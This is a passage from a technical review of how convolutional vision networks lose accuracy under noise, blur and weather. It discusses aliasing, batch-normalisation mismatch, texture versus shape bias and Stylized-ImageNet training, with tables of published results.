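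The sensitivity maps also differ between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on its dataset, training method and design. A developer would have to measure a driving network's own map rather than use one from ResNet-50.

### How filters and downsampling pass on noise

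Noise creates false edges in the output of the network's first filters. On a plain grey wall, the edge filter described earlier should output zero. If the image has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30, the output varies around zero with a standard deviation of 30 × √6, or about 73, because the filter combines six pixels. The network then sets negative values to zero, which leaves about half of these false edges for later layers to process. The dark coat against white snow still stands out because its output is 540. A coat with a tenth of that contrast gives an output of 54, which is less than the noise's standard deviation.

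Larger filters can average out more noise. Averaging a block of $k \times k$ pixels divides the variance of independent noise by $k^2$, so by 9 for a 3×3 block and 49 for a 7×7. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports the same quadratic relation for the size of a network's first filters and for the factor by which it shrinks the image, provided that it smooths the image first. This helps explain why networks with larger first filters resist Gaussian noise better. The calculation depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. A large snowflake close to the lens changes many neighbouring pixels together, so averaging over a small block does little to remove it.

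Shrinking the feature maps causes a separate problem called aliasing. A downsampling layer typically keeps every second value in each direction. If the values alternate quickly, the result depends on which ones the layer keeps, and a fine pattern can turn into a false coarse one. Aliasing in time makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards, because the camera takes too few pictures per second.

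Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example, in which max pooling keeps the larger value of each pair:

| | Original row | Row shifted by one position |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Max pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Max pooling with smoothing | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

Moving the pattern by one position turns stripes into a uniform surface. The last row shows Zhang's remedy, which takes the larger value at every position, smooths the results with a weighted average of three neighbours, and then keeps every second one. The two outputs now differ by 0.25 instead of as much as 1.

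Shifting an image by one pixel can change the class a network predicts, as Azulay and Weiss showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018). Noise and other corruptions with a lot of high-frequency content give the downsampling layers more to alias.

Zhang tested the remedy by adding smoothing to ResNet-50 and retraining it. With the strongest filter he tried on ImageNet, the mCE fell from 76.4 to 73.4. The average error on corrupted images fell by 2.5 percentage points, while clean accuracy rose by less than one point, so the gain went beyond a general improvement in accuracy. On ImageNet-P, the network changed its prediction at 6.9% of the steps instead of 7.9%. The gains were larger for noise and pixelation than for other corruptions, as one would expect if aliasing were a cause.

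Smoothing helped in this experiment, but reduced aliasing may not be the only reason. It also improved the scores under defocus and zoom blur, which leave little fine detail to alias. Zhang interprets smoothing as a regulariser, which steers training towards solutions that work better on new images. In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested networks with this kind of smoothing and found relatively little improvement in stability on ImageNet. For images unlike those in the training set, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the prediction.

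Networks could in principle learn to smooth their own signals before downsampling. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found that an image classifier able to do so still had aliasing in its intermediate layers. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, conclude that varied training images alone can't prevent aliasing, because in some places the network's design doesn't let it learn to smooth. They added fixed smoothing filters in those places, and results on ImageNet-C improved substantially.

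*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out that setting negative values to zero creates new high frequencies, so smoothing before downsampling does not remove all the aliasing. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) derives a way to measure aliasing in a convolutional layer and links it to the layer's numerical stability. Neither finding shows how much accuracy networks lose to aliasing in rain or snow. Zhang's 3-point reduction in mCE suggests that aliasing does contribute to errors on ImageNet-C, but only modestly.

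### Stored averages that no longer fit

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, have batch normalisation layers between their convolutions. During training, the network processes images in batches. For each filter, the layer calculates the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the outputs over all positions and images in the batch, and rescales every output $x$:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

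Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with the network's other weights. After training, the layer uses stored values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, estimated over the training images, instead of calculating them from each batch, so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others processed with it. The stored values suit images like those in the training set.

Suppose a filter's outputs on the training images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Suppose also that fog reduces every output to a quarter of its value, and that noise raises the mean to 18 and the standard deviation to 8. The table uses these invented numbers to track three typical outputs: one standard deviation below the mean, at the mean, and one standard deviation above it.

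| | Filter outputs | Rescaled with stored values | Negatives set to zero | Rescaled with the image's own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6, 10, 14 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Fog | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | −2.1, −1.9, −1.6 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Noise | 10, 18, 26 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 | −1, 0, 1 |

In fog, the filter still responds more strongly in some places than in others, but rescaling with the stored values makes every output negative, so the next layer receives only zeros. In noise, the next layer receives a strong signal where it would normally receive none. Rescaling with the mean and standard deviation of the corrupted images instead fixes both problems in this example. Real noise also changes which positions have the highest outputs, which no rescaling can undo.

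The later layers' weights suit normalised inputs, so these layers process the distorted signals wrongly and pass the errors on. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared ResNet-50's internal outputs for clean images with those for the same images with Gaussian noise. The outputs became less similar with each increase in noise severity. Recalculating the means and variances made them more similar at every severity, but did not completely remove the difference.

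Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested this intervention on 25 networks in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. They replaced the stored values with values calculated from the corrupted images and left every weight unchanged. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Every group of networks improved. Mismatched stored values are therefore a cause of the errors, and recalculating them is a practical remedy.

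In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, corruption lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 points, and using the new means and variances restored 11.5 of them, or just under a third. That is weaker support than they suggest when they say that differences in means and variances can explain most of the loss. They also found that error rose with the size of the shift in means and variances, but this is only a correlation, since a stronger corruption both shifts these values and destroys information. The size of the shift still predicted the error after the correction, so something besides the mismatch must have been increasing the error.

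Removing batch normalisation does not remove the weakness. Schneider and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-50 without it, which reached mCEs of 72.0 and 72.4, better than the ordinary network's 76.7 but far worse than the corrected network's 62.2. They suggest that the signals shift in these networks too, but that the shift is harder to correct because no layer stores the means and variances separately. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compared matched networks with and without batch normalisation on small pictures of digits and clothes. The networks with it often stayed accurate in weak noise, but their accuracy dropped more abruptly once the noise passed a moderate level. Batch normalisation may make the failure more sudden, though results on such simple pictures are weak evidence about road scenes.

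Other experiments confirm that the mismatch still matters. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), a network with fixed weights scored 57.7% on the strongest corruptions of CIFAR-10-C using its stored normalisation values. Using each batch's own values, and averaging the network's outputs for each image and its mirror image, raised the score to 79.9%. Because the experiment made both changes together, normalisation may explain only part of the gain. Benz and colleagues changed only the normalisation values and gained roughly 10 points with most networks on the same benchmark, averaged over all severities.

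*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a related failure in a driving network that combines a camera with lidar. Because the network was trained on batches that mixed clean and corrupted inputs, the stored values drifted to a compromise that fitted neither. Under severe corruption, the internal signals shrank sharply and the network's estimate of its own uncertainty fell to its minimum across the whole image. A driving system that used this estimate could treat a badly corrupted image as reliable. The developers solved the problem by freezing the stored values before the mixed training.

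The mismatch matters more in some networks than in others. Schneider and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Recalculating the stored means and variances changed the smaller network's mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6, and made the largest network's score slightly worse. This suggests that the range of training images affects how far a corruption shifts the signals inside a network. Vision transformers usually have layer normalisation, which calculates its means and variances from the current image and stores none, so they do not have this mismatch.

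### Learning one distortion at a time

Ordinary training does not force a network to learn the features that people use. Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the high frequencies. The pictures looked nearly blank to people, yet the networks classified about half of them correctly. Other networks were right more than 30% of the time on pictures that looked like blobs of colour. Fine detail that people can hardly see evidently helps networks classify clean photographs, but much of it disappears in noise or blur.

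In early comparisons, people's vision coped much better than networks did with such changes. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online and excluded one who did very badly on clean pictures. The participants had to tell ten breeds of dog apart in pictures with Gaussian noise or blur. They saw the most distorted version of each picture first, so they couldn't rely on having seen a clearer one. Dodge and Karam used the same procedure to test three networks, including ResNet-50.

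People and networks were about equally accurate on clean pictures, but people were much more accurate on distorted ones. People's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' fell faster with noise. Even after further training on noisy or blurred pictures, the networks remained much less accurate than people. Their mistakes also showed little correlation with people's. Dodge and Karam suggested that the filters might respond to textures, which noise obscures, but their experiment did not test this.

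Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran a larger laboratory comparison, with 82,880 trials and twelve kinds of distortion. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then chose one of 16 broad classes. Most of the experiments had five or six participants. The study compared them with three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

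| People's advantage over the networks | Changes to the picture |
|---|---|
| Little or none | greyscale, altered colours |
| Small | low contrast, shifted waves (phase noise), equalised wave strengths |
| Larger | uniform noise, blur, removal of low frequencies, rotation, three kinds of scrambling |

As the pictures got worse, people kept spreading their answers fairly evenly over the 16 classes, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. In strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost everything as a bottle. This comparison shows that the networks are less robust than people, but not why, because the networks and the human visual system differ in structure, experience and much else.

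Geirhos and colleagues kept the network design fixed and changed the training pictures. They trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of distortion, and every copy beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. The design can therefore cope with strong noise, so an ordinary network's weakness under that noise comes at least partly from its training pictures.

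The benefit often did not carry over to other distortions. Uniform noise alters every pixel and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, but the two look similar to people. A copy trained on either noise and tested on the other scored close to the 6% expected from random guessing. More varied training did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on eight kinds of picture, including one of these noises but not the other. It did well on all eight but scored only about 11 to 14% on the omitted noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

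This result has become a standard argument against preparing a network for bad conditions by training on each of them, but it doesn't hold for every pair of distortions. In Yin and colleagues' tests, training ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, from 42% to 68%. On CIFAR-10-C, they also trained networks on all but one of the available corruptions and tested each network on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 82% to 90% at low contrast. The networks tested on impulse noise had trained on other types of noise, so it wasn't a wholly new kind of distortion.

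The difference between the two sets of results probably depends on how similar the training and test pictures were. Geirhos and colleagues removed the colour from their uniform-noise pictures and reduced the contrast to 30% before adding the noise, so the pictures with the two kinds of noise differed in more than the pattern of specks. They may also have tested stronger noise than Yin and colleagues did. Training on simulated snow therefore may or may not help with real snow, and a carmaker can find out only by testing on real snow.

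Geirhos and colleagues' finding that trained networks beat people also seems to conflict with Dodge and Karam's, but the first experiment favoured the networks and the second favoured people. Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on roughly 250,000 pictures, about a fifth of ImageNet, while Dodge and Karam had only 250 pictures with which to train theirs further. Dodge and Karam's participants could also look at a picture for as long as they liked and compare it with examples of each breed.

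The LAION-C results showed that by 2025 people no longer had a general advantage over networks. The best network in those tests had trained on a vast range of web pictures, which fits the view that narrow training was a large part of the earlier problem, although it also differed from older networks in size and design. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports better results on corrupted images from a training method that is modelled on how human vision develops and uses no distorted pictures.

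## Whether convolutional networks recognise texture or shape

A person can recognise a cat by its outline alone. If a network relies on the texture of the cat's fur instead, noise or falling snow can hide that texture while the cat remains obvious to people. Dodge and Karam suggested a similar explanation in 2017.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed the texture hypothesis, that convolutional networks rely more on textures than on the global shapes of objects. Such a network would identify an elephant mainly by its wrinkled skin. The common view at the time, which the paper calls the shape hypothesis, was that early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine the parts into whole objects.

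### How much small patches reveal

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a network that cannot use global shape. BagNet replaces many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which keeps the receptive field small. It scores each small patch of the image for every class and then averages the scores, regardless of the patches' positions.

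Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable.

| Network | Largest patch it can use | Share of the image | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% |
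| ResNet-50 | whole image | 100% | 92.9% |

BagNet-17 is about as accurate as AlexNet, and BagNet-33 is only 6.5 points behind ResNet-50, so local features are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 may classify them differently, since it can also combine information from across the image. Local features are also not necessarily textures, because a 33×33-pixel patch can contain an eye or a beak.

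### The cue-conflict experiment

To find out whether ordinary networks use texture or shape, Geirhos and colleagues first tested them on pictures with little or no texture. The networks were much less accurate than people on black silhouettes, and even further behind on edge drawings. But networks often fail on kinds of pictures that were missing from their training, so these results could not show which cue they use. The researchers needed pictures that looked more like photographs and combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

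The researchers collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, bottle and elephant. They also collected 48 textures, three for each category. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the bottle textures showed many bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any picture that at least one of the study's four networks misclassified.

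They then combined objects and textures by style transfer, a method that uses the internal outputs of a trained network. If $F_{ik}$ is the output of filter $i$ at position $k$, the method describes a texture by the sums

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

These sums measure which filters respond together, but not where in an image they respond. The program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the picture's filter outputs are close to those of the object photograph and its sums are close to those of the texture. One resulting picture shows a cat with elephant skin.

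The researchers made five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture category, or 1,280 pictures. Ten people viewed all of them. As in the earlier comparison by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, they saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers asked them to choose the category they saw and told them there were no right or wrong answers. The four networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers converted the networks' ImageNet classes into the 16 categories.

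In 80 of the pictures, the shape and the texture came from the same category. The researchers left these out and calculated the shape bias from the other 1,200:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that name the shape's category, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that name the texture's category. Answers that name neither do not count.

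People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet's was 42.9%, GoogLeNet's 31.2%, ResNet-50's 22.1% and VGG-16's 17.2%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and no kind of cat was among its three most probable classes.

Some control experiments supported this result. When the researchers asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, these participants still had a substantial shape bias. Networks that were much deeper, wider or more compressed also favoured texture, as did one trained on a different collection of photographs. In another control, the researchers created the conflict without style transfer by cutting textures to the outlines of objects and putting them on a white background. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced, so its size depends partly on how researchers make the pictures.

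### How training sets the bias

The texture bias could come from the design of convolutional networks or from their training. Geirhos and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 design reached a shape bias of 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the style of a random painting replaces each picture's texture. The design alone therefore doesn't determine the bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined which parts of ordinary training matter most.

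They first checked whether shape is harder for these networks to learn. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter than the small ones. These networks can therefore learn shape readily when the task requires it.

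Random cropping, a common step in ImageNet training, makes shape less useful for recognising objects. It varies the training pictures by cutting out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarging it. A crop that small may show a dog's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

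They also distorted the colours of the training pictures and added blur and noise. The table shows ResNet-50's results as they combined these changes. All values are percentages, and those in the second and third columns are calculated from all answers to the cue-conflict pictures.

| Training | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
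| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Also with more frequent changes and longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Changes to the training pictures had by far the largest effect on the bias. The training objective, which is the task the network learns, such as naming the object or working out how far a picture has been rotated, had a smaller effect. SimCLR, an objective that uses no labels, produced a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But training with labels on pictures altered in the same way as SimCLR's gave 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage.

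Network design also had little effect. Replacing the convolutions in ResNet-50 with attention only lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. A network built to resemble the visual system of primates had a shape bias of 20.3%. The difference between two copies of AlexNet was larger. Hermann and colleagues' copy had a shape bias of 28.2%, compared with 42.9% for the one Geirhos and colleagues tested, probably because the two were trained differently.

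A network with a low shape bias can still detect shape, even if it makes little use of that information in its answers. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It identified the shape in 77.9% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. In both networks, the layers after the one tested lost some of the information about shape.

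### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the cue-conflict result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that preferring one of two conflicting cues is different from relying on that cue in normal pictures. A network might follow the texture in a conflict only because the texture is more conspicuous.

They also make three criticisms of the experiment itself. The textures contained colour and parts of contours, so a network that named the "texture" class may have used these instead. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. The icons on the response screen showed object outlines, which may have prompted people to answer by shape.

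The control with cut-out textures supports the second criticism, because the networks' texture bias was weaker when the background was white. The third criticism is plausible but untested. Participants who had to name textures used the same icons, so their continued shape bias does not rule it out.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to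 greyscale.

Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives each participant group's or network's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
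| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (recent convolutional network) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| MobileNetV3 (small convolutional network) | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (transformer trained on captioned images) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape and had no inherent bias towards texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 show that training can greatly reduce this dependence, which agrees with Hermann and colleagues. However, the modern training also included pictures with pieces erased or replaced, so part of the gain may come from exposure to broken-up pictures.

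Burgert and colleagues' ranking of the cues is less secure, because their test did not remove each cue to the same extent. They measured that shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape, while a bilateral filter nearly identical to the one in the test left about 52% of the texture. Accuracy could therefore have fallen more after shuffling partly because shuffling altered the images more strongly.

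Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues drew these edges on unshuffled pictures. With an 8×8 grid, the edges alone reduced the accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of normal, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. The edges accounted for about half the loss, although they also interrupted some real contours. ConvNeXt V2 kept 91% of its normal accuracy with the edges alone and 35% after shuffling, so most of its loss came from rearranging the pieces.

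How much a network relies on texture also depends on the task. ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with 80% in the 16-category test. Fine surface detail probably matters more for telling similar breeds of dog apart than for telling a dog from a car. Local shape was still the more important cue for 88% of the classes. Networks trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Burgert and colleagues did not test road scenes.

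### Testing shape and texture separately

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both the cue-conflict pictures and the formula. They asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in each picture, and the participants identified the shape 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Part of people's 95.9% shape bias may therefore come from textures they could not recognise. The criticism weakens the result for networks less, because networks named the texture more often even though people found it harder to recognise.

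Shape bias does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that picks the shape category for 8% of the pictures and the texture category for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that picks them for 80% and 20%. The cue-conflict test is also limited to 16 categories, so it may not record a network's first choice. If that choice is "rabbit", which is not one of the categories, and the next is "cat", the test may count the answer as "cat".

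Kim and colleagues designed a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that tests shape and texture separately. Ten of its classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry or cheetah. To isolate shape, a program blurs the object's surface and draws its contours in white on black. To isolate texture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them to remove larger structures. The dataset has 6,000 pictures. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

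The score for each cue depends on how high the network ranks the correct class among all its classes:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_n}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures and $r_n$ is the rank of the correct class for picture $n$. A picture scores 1 if the correct class is ranked first, 0.5 if it is second and 0.01 if it is hundredth. The table compares these scores with the shape bias that Kim and colleagues measured on the old pictures.

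| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

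The last three rows show that the ratio can be misleading. Modern training made ResNet-50 much better at recognising shapes, but its shape bias hardly changed because it also became better at recognising textures. Adversarial training more than tripled the shape bias, yet the network became worse at recognising either cue on its own. A developer who chose a network for its high shape bias could therefore get one that is worse at recognising shapes.

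An ordinary ResNet-50 did about equally well with shape and texture in this test, which contradicts the claim that convolutional networks have a strong general bias towards texture. The BagNets, which use only small patches of the image, did well with textures and poorly with shapes, as expected. Across the convolutional networks, shape sensitivity rose with the size of the receptive field, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The networks also differ in depth and overall accuracy, so this doesn't show that larger receptive fields cause greater shape sensitivity.

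REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its white contours on black are unlike ordinary photographs, the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing classes that networks can recognise from a single cue. Convolutional networks named 46% of the shapes correctly, compared with 4% in the cue-conflict pictures when all the classes were available. But choosing such classes limits the results to objects with a distinctive shape or texture. With more ambiguous classes, the test no longer detected the changes Kim and colleagues expected from different training methods. They had also used agreement with these expectations as evidence that the test works, so that part of the evidence depends on the expectations being correct.

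The test measures how well a network recognises shape and texture in separate pictures, whereas the original measures which one it follows when they conflict. A network can recognise both equally well and still follow the texture in a conflict, so the ResNet-50 result does not refute the cue-conflict result. It does show that "biased towards texture" is a poor description of everything the network can recognise.

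### Where texture ends and local shape begins

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions:

| | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | a region whose statistics are the same throughout, even if it contains small shapes | the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form |
| Burgert and colleagues | repeated patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail | contours and spatial arrangement, in whole objects and their parts |
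| Kim and colleagues | a pattern that repeats consistently in patches of various sizes | geometric structure that does not repeat, in whole objects and their parts |

One cue-conflict picture has the shape of an aeroplane and a texture made of clocks. A network may label it "clock" because it detects a round face with hands. Geirhos and colleagues count this as classification by texture, since the repeated clocks have similar statistics throughout. Burgert and colleagues could reasonably attribute the same label to local shape, because the outline of each clock face is a contour.

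Shuffling small pieces of an image does not distinguish between the two explanations either. BagNet-33, for example, uses patches of 33×33 pixels and ignores their arrangement. In a picture of 224×224 pixels shuffled on a 6×6 grid, only about 2% of all possible patches of that size lie within a single piece, and the rest cross at least one artificial edge. A network like this would probably lose much of its accuracy even if it had learned only to match patches of fur, feathers and bark. The basic ResNet-50's fall to 28% could therefore reflect reliance on either coarse textures or local shape.

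The result is harder to explain if the network relies only on very fine texture, such as single hairs, because about 65% of 9×9-pixel patches would lie within a single piece and so survive the shuffling. Evidence that networks use single parts, such as eyes and wheels, would also count against the texture hypothesis as Geirhos and colleagues define it, because a single part does not repeat as texture does. They originally contrasted texture with global shape, a distinction that mostly left out such parts.

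The 3×3 grid is a weak test of global shape. Its pieces are about 75 pixels wide, large enough to contain a cat's whole head, and people kept 97% of their accuracy. People could do this task without global shape, but they may still use it when the picture is intact. For the same reason, the basic ResNet-50's 83% is weak evidence of how much it uses global shape in intact pictures.

On both accounts, ordinary ImageNet training produces networks that depend heavily on detail within small regions. Experiments on both sides show that different training can reduce this dependence. Noise can obscure fur, and a snowflake near the lens can cover an eye or a wheel, so reliance on either kind of local detail could explain some of the errors in bad weather. The accounts differ more on the remedy. If reliance on texture causes these errors, a network that learns to use global shape should make fewer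 of them.

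## Training on stylised images, and whether shape bias explains the gain

Geirhos and colleagues tested this prediction by training networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicates the class. The networks became more robust to noise, snow and most of the other corruptions in ImageNet-C, and the researchers attributed this to greater use of shape. Later experiments confirmed the gain but cast doubt on the explanation, because a network can become more shape-biased without becoming more robust. Most of the benefit seems to come from the variety of the stylised pictures.

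### Photographs in the style of paintings

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) by giving each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A stylised lemur may keep most of its outline, but dabs of blue and ochre replace its fur. They stylised each photograph only once, so SIN has as many images as ImageNet.

The style-transfer method is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie published in 2017. A trained network processes both the photograph and the painting. For each filter, the program calculates the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the outputs over all positions in each picture. It then adjusts the photograph's outputs $x$ so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the painting's outputs $y$:

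$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

A decoder, another trained network, turns the adjusted outputs back into a picture. The formula resembles batch normalisation, but uses the values of a single picture and takes the final scale and offset from the painting.

Suppose a filter for fine stripes outputs 14 on a zebra's flank and 6 on the sky, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 over the whole photograph. If the painting has few stripes, and the filter's outputs on it have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the photograph's two outputs become 4 and 2. The flank still has a higher output than the sky, so the picture keeps its layout, but the typical strength of the stripes now comes from the painting.

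The cue-conflict pictures came from a different method than the SIN pictures, one that would have been too slow for all of ImageNet. Using two methods also meant that a network trained on SIN could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the peculiarities of the method that produced the test pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on SIN to check that stylisation removes local information. BagNets use only small patches of an image. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent.

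| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on SIN | Trained on SIN, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

BagNet-9 is 60 points less accurate on SIN than on ImageNet, while ResNet-50 is only 14 points less accurate. This shows that larger regions are more useful for classifying stylised pictures. The regions do not need to contain the whole outline, however, because BagNet-33 classifies almost half of the pictures correctly using patches 33 pixels wide, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

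An ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 16.4% on SIN, but the ResNet-50 trained on SIN scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that features learned from SIN work well on ordinary photographs. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they started the SIN training from weights already trained on ImageNet, and the network may have retained some of its earlier ability. They did this because it gave better results than starting from scratch.

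### Robustness after three kinds of training

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in three ways. They trained one copy on SIN alone and another on SIN and ImageNet combined, which doubled the size of the training set. For the third, they fine-tuned the jointly trained network on ImageNet alone, using a smaller learning rate so that each step changed the weights less.

The table compares these networks with a standard ResNet-50. Lower is better for the mCE and the corruption errors below it, and higher is better for clean accuracy and detection.

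| | Standard | SIN alone | SIN and ImageNet | Joint training, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 60.2 | 74.6 | 76.7 |
| mCE | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 73.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Snow | 77.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
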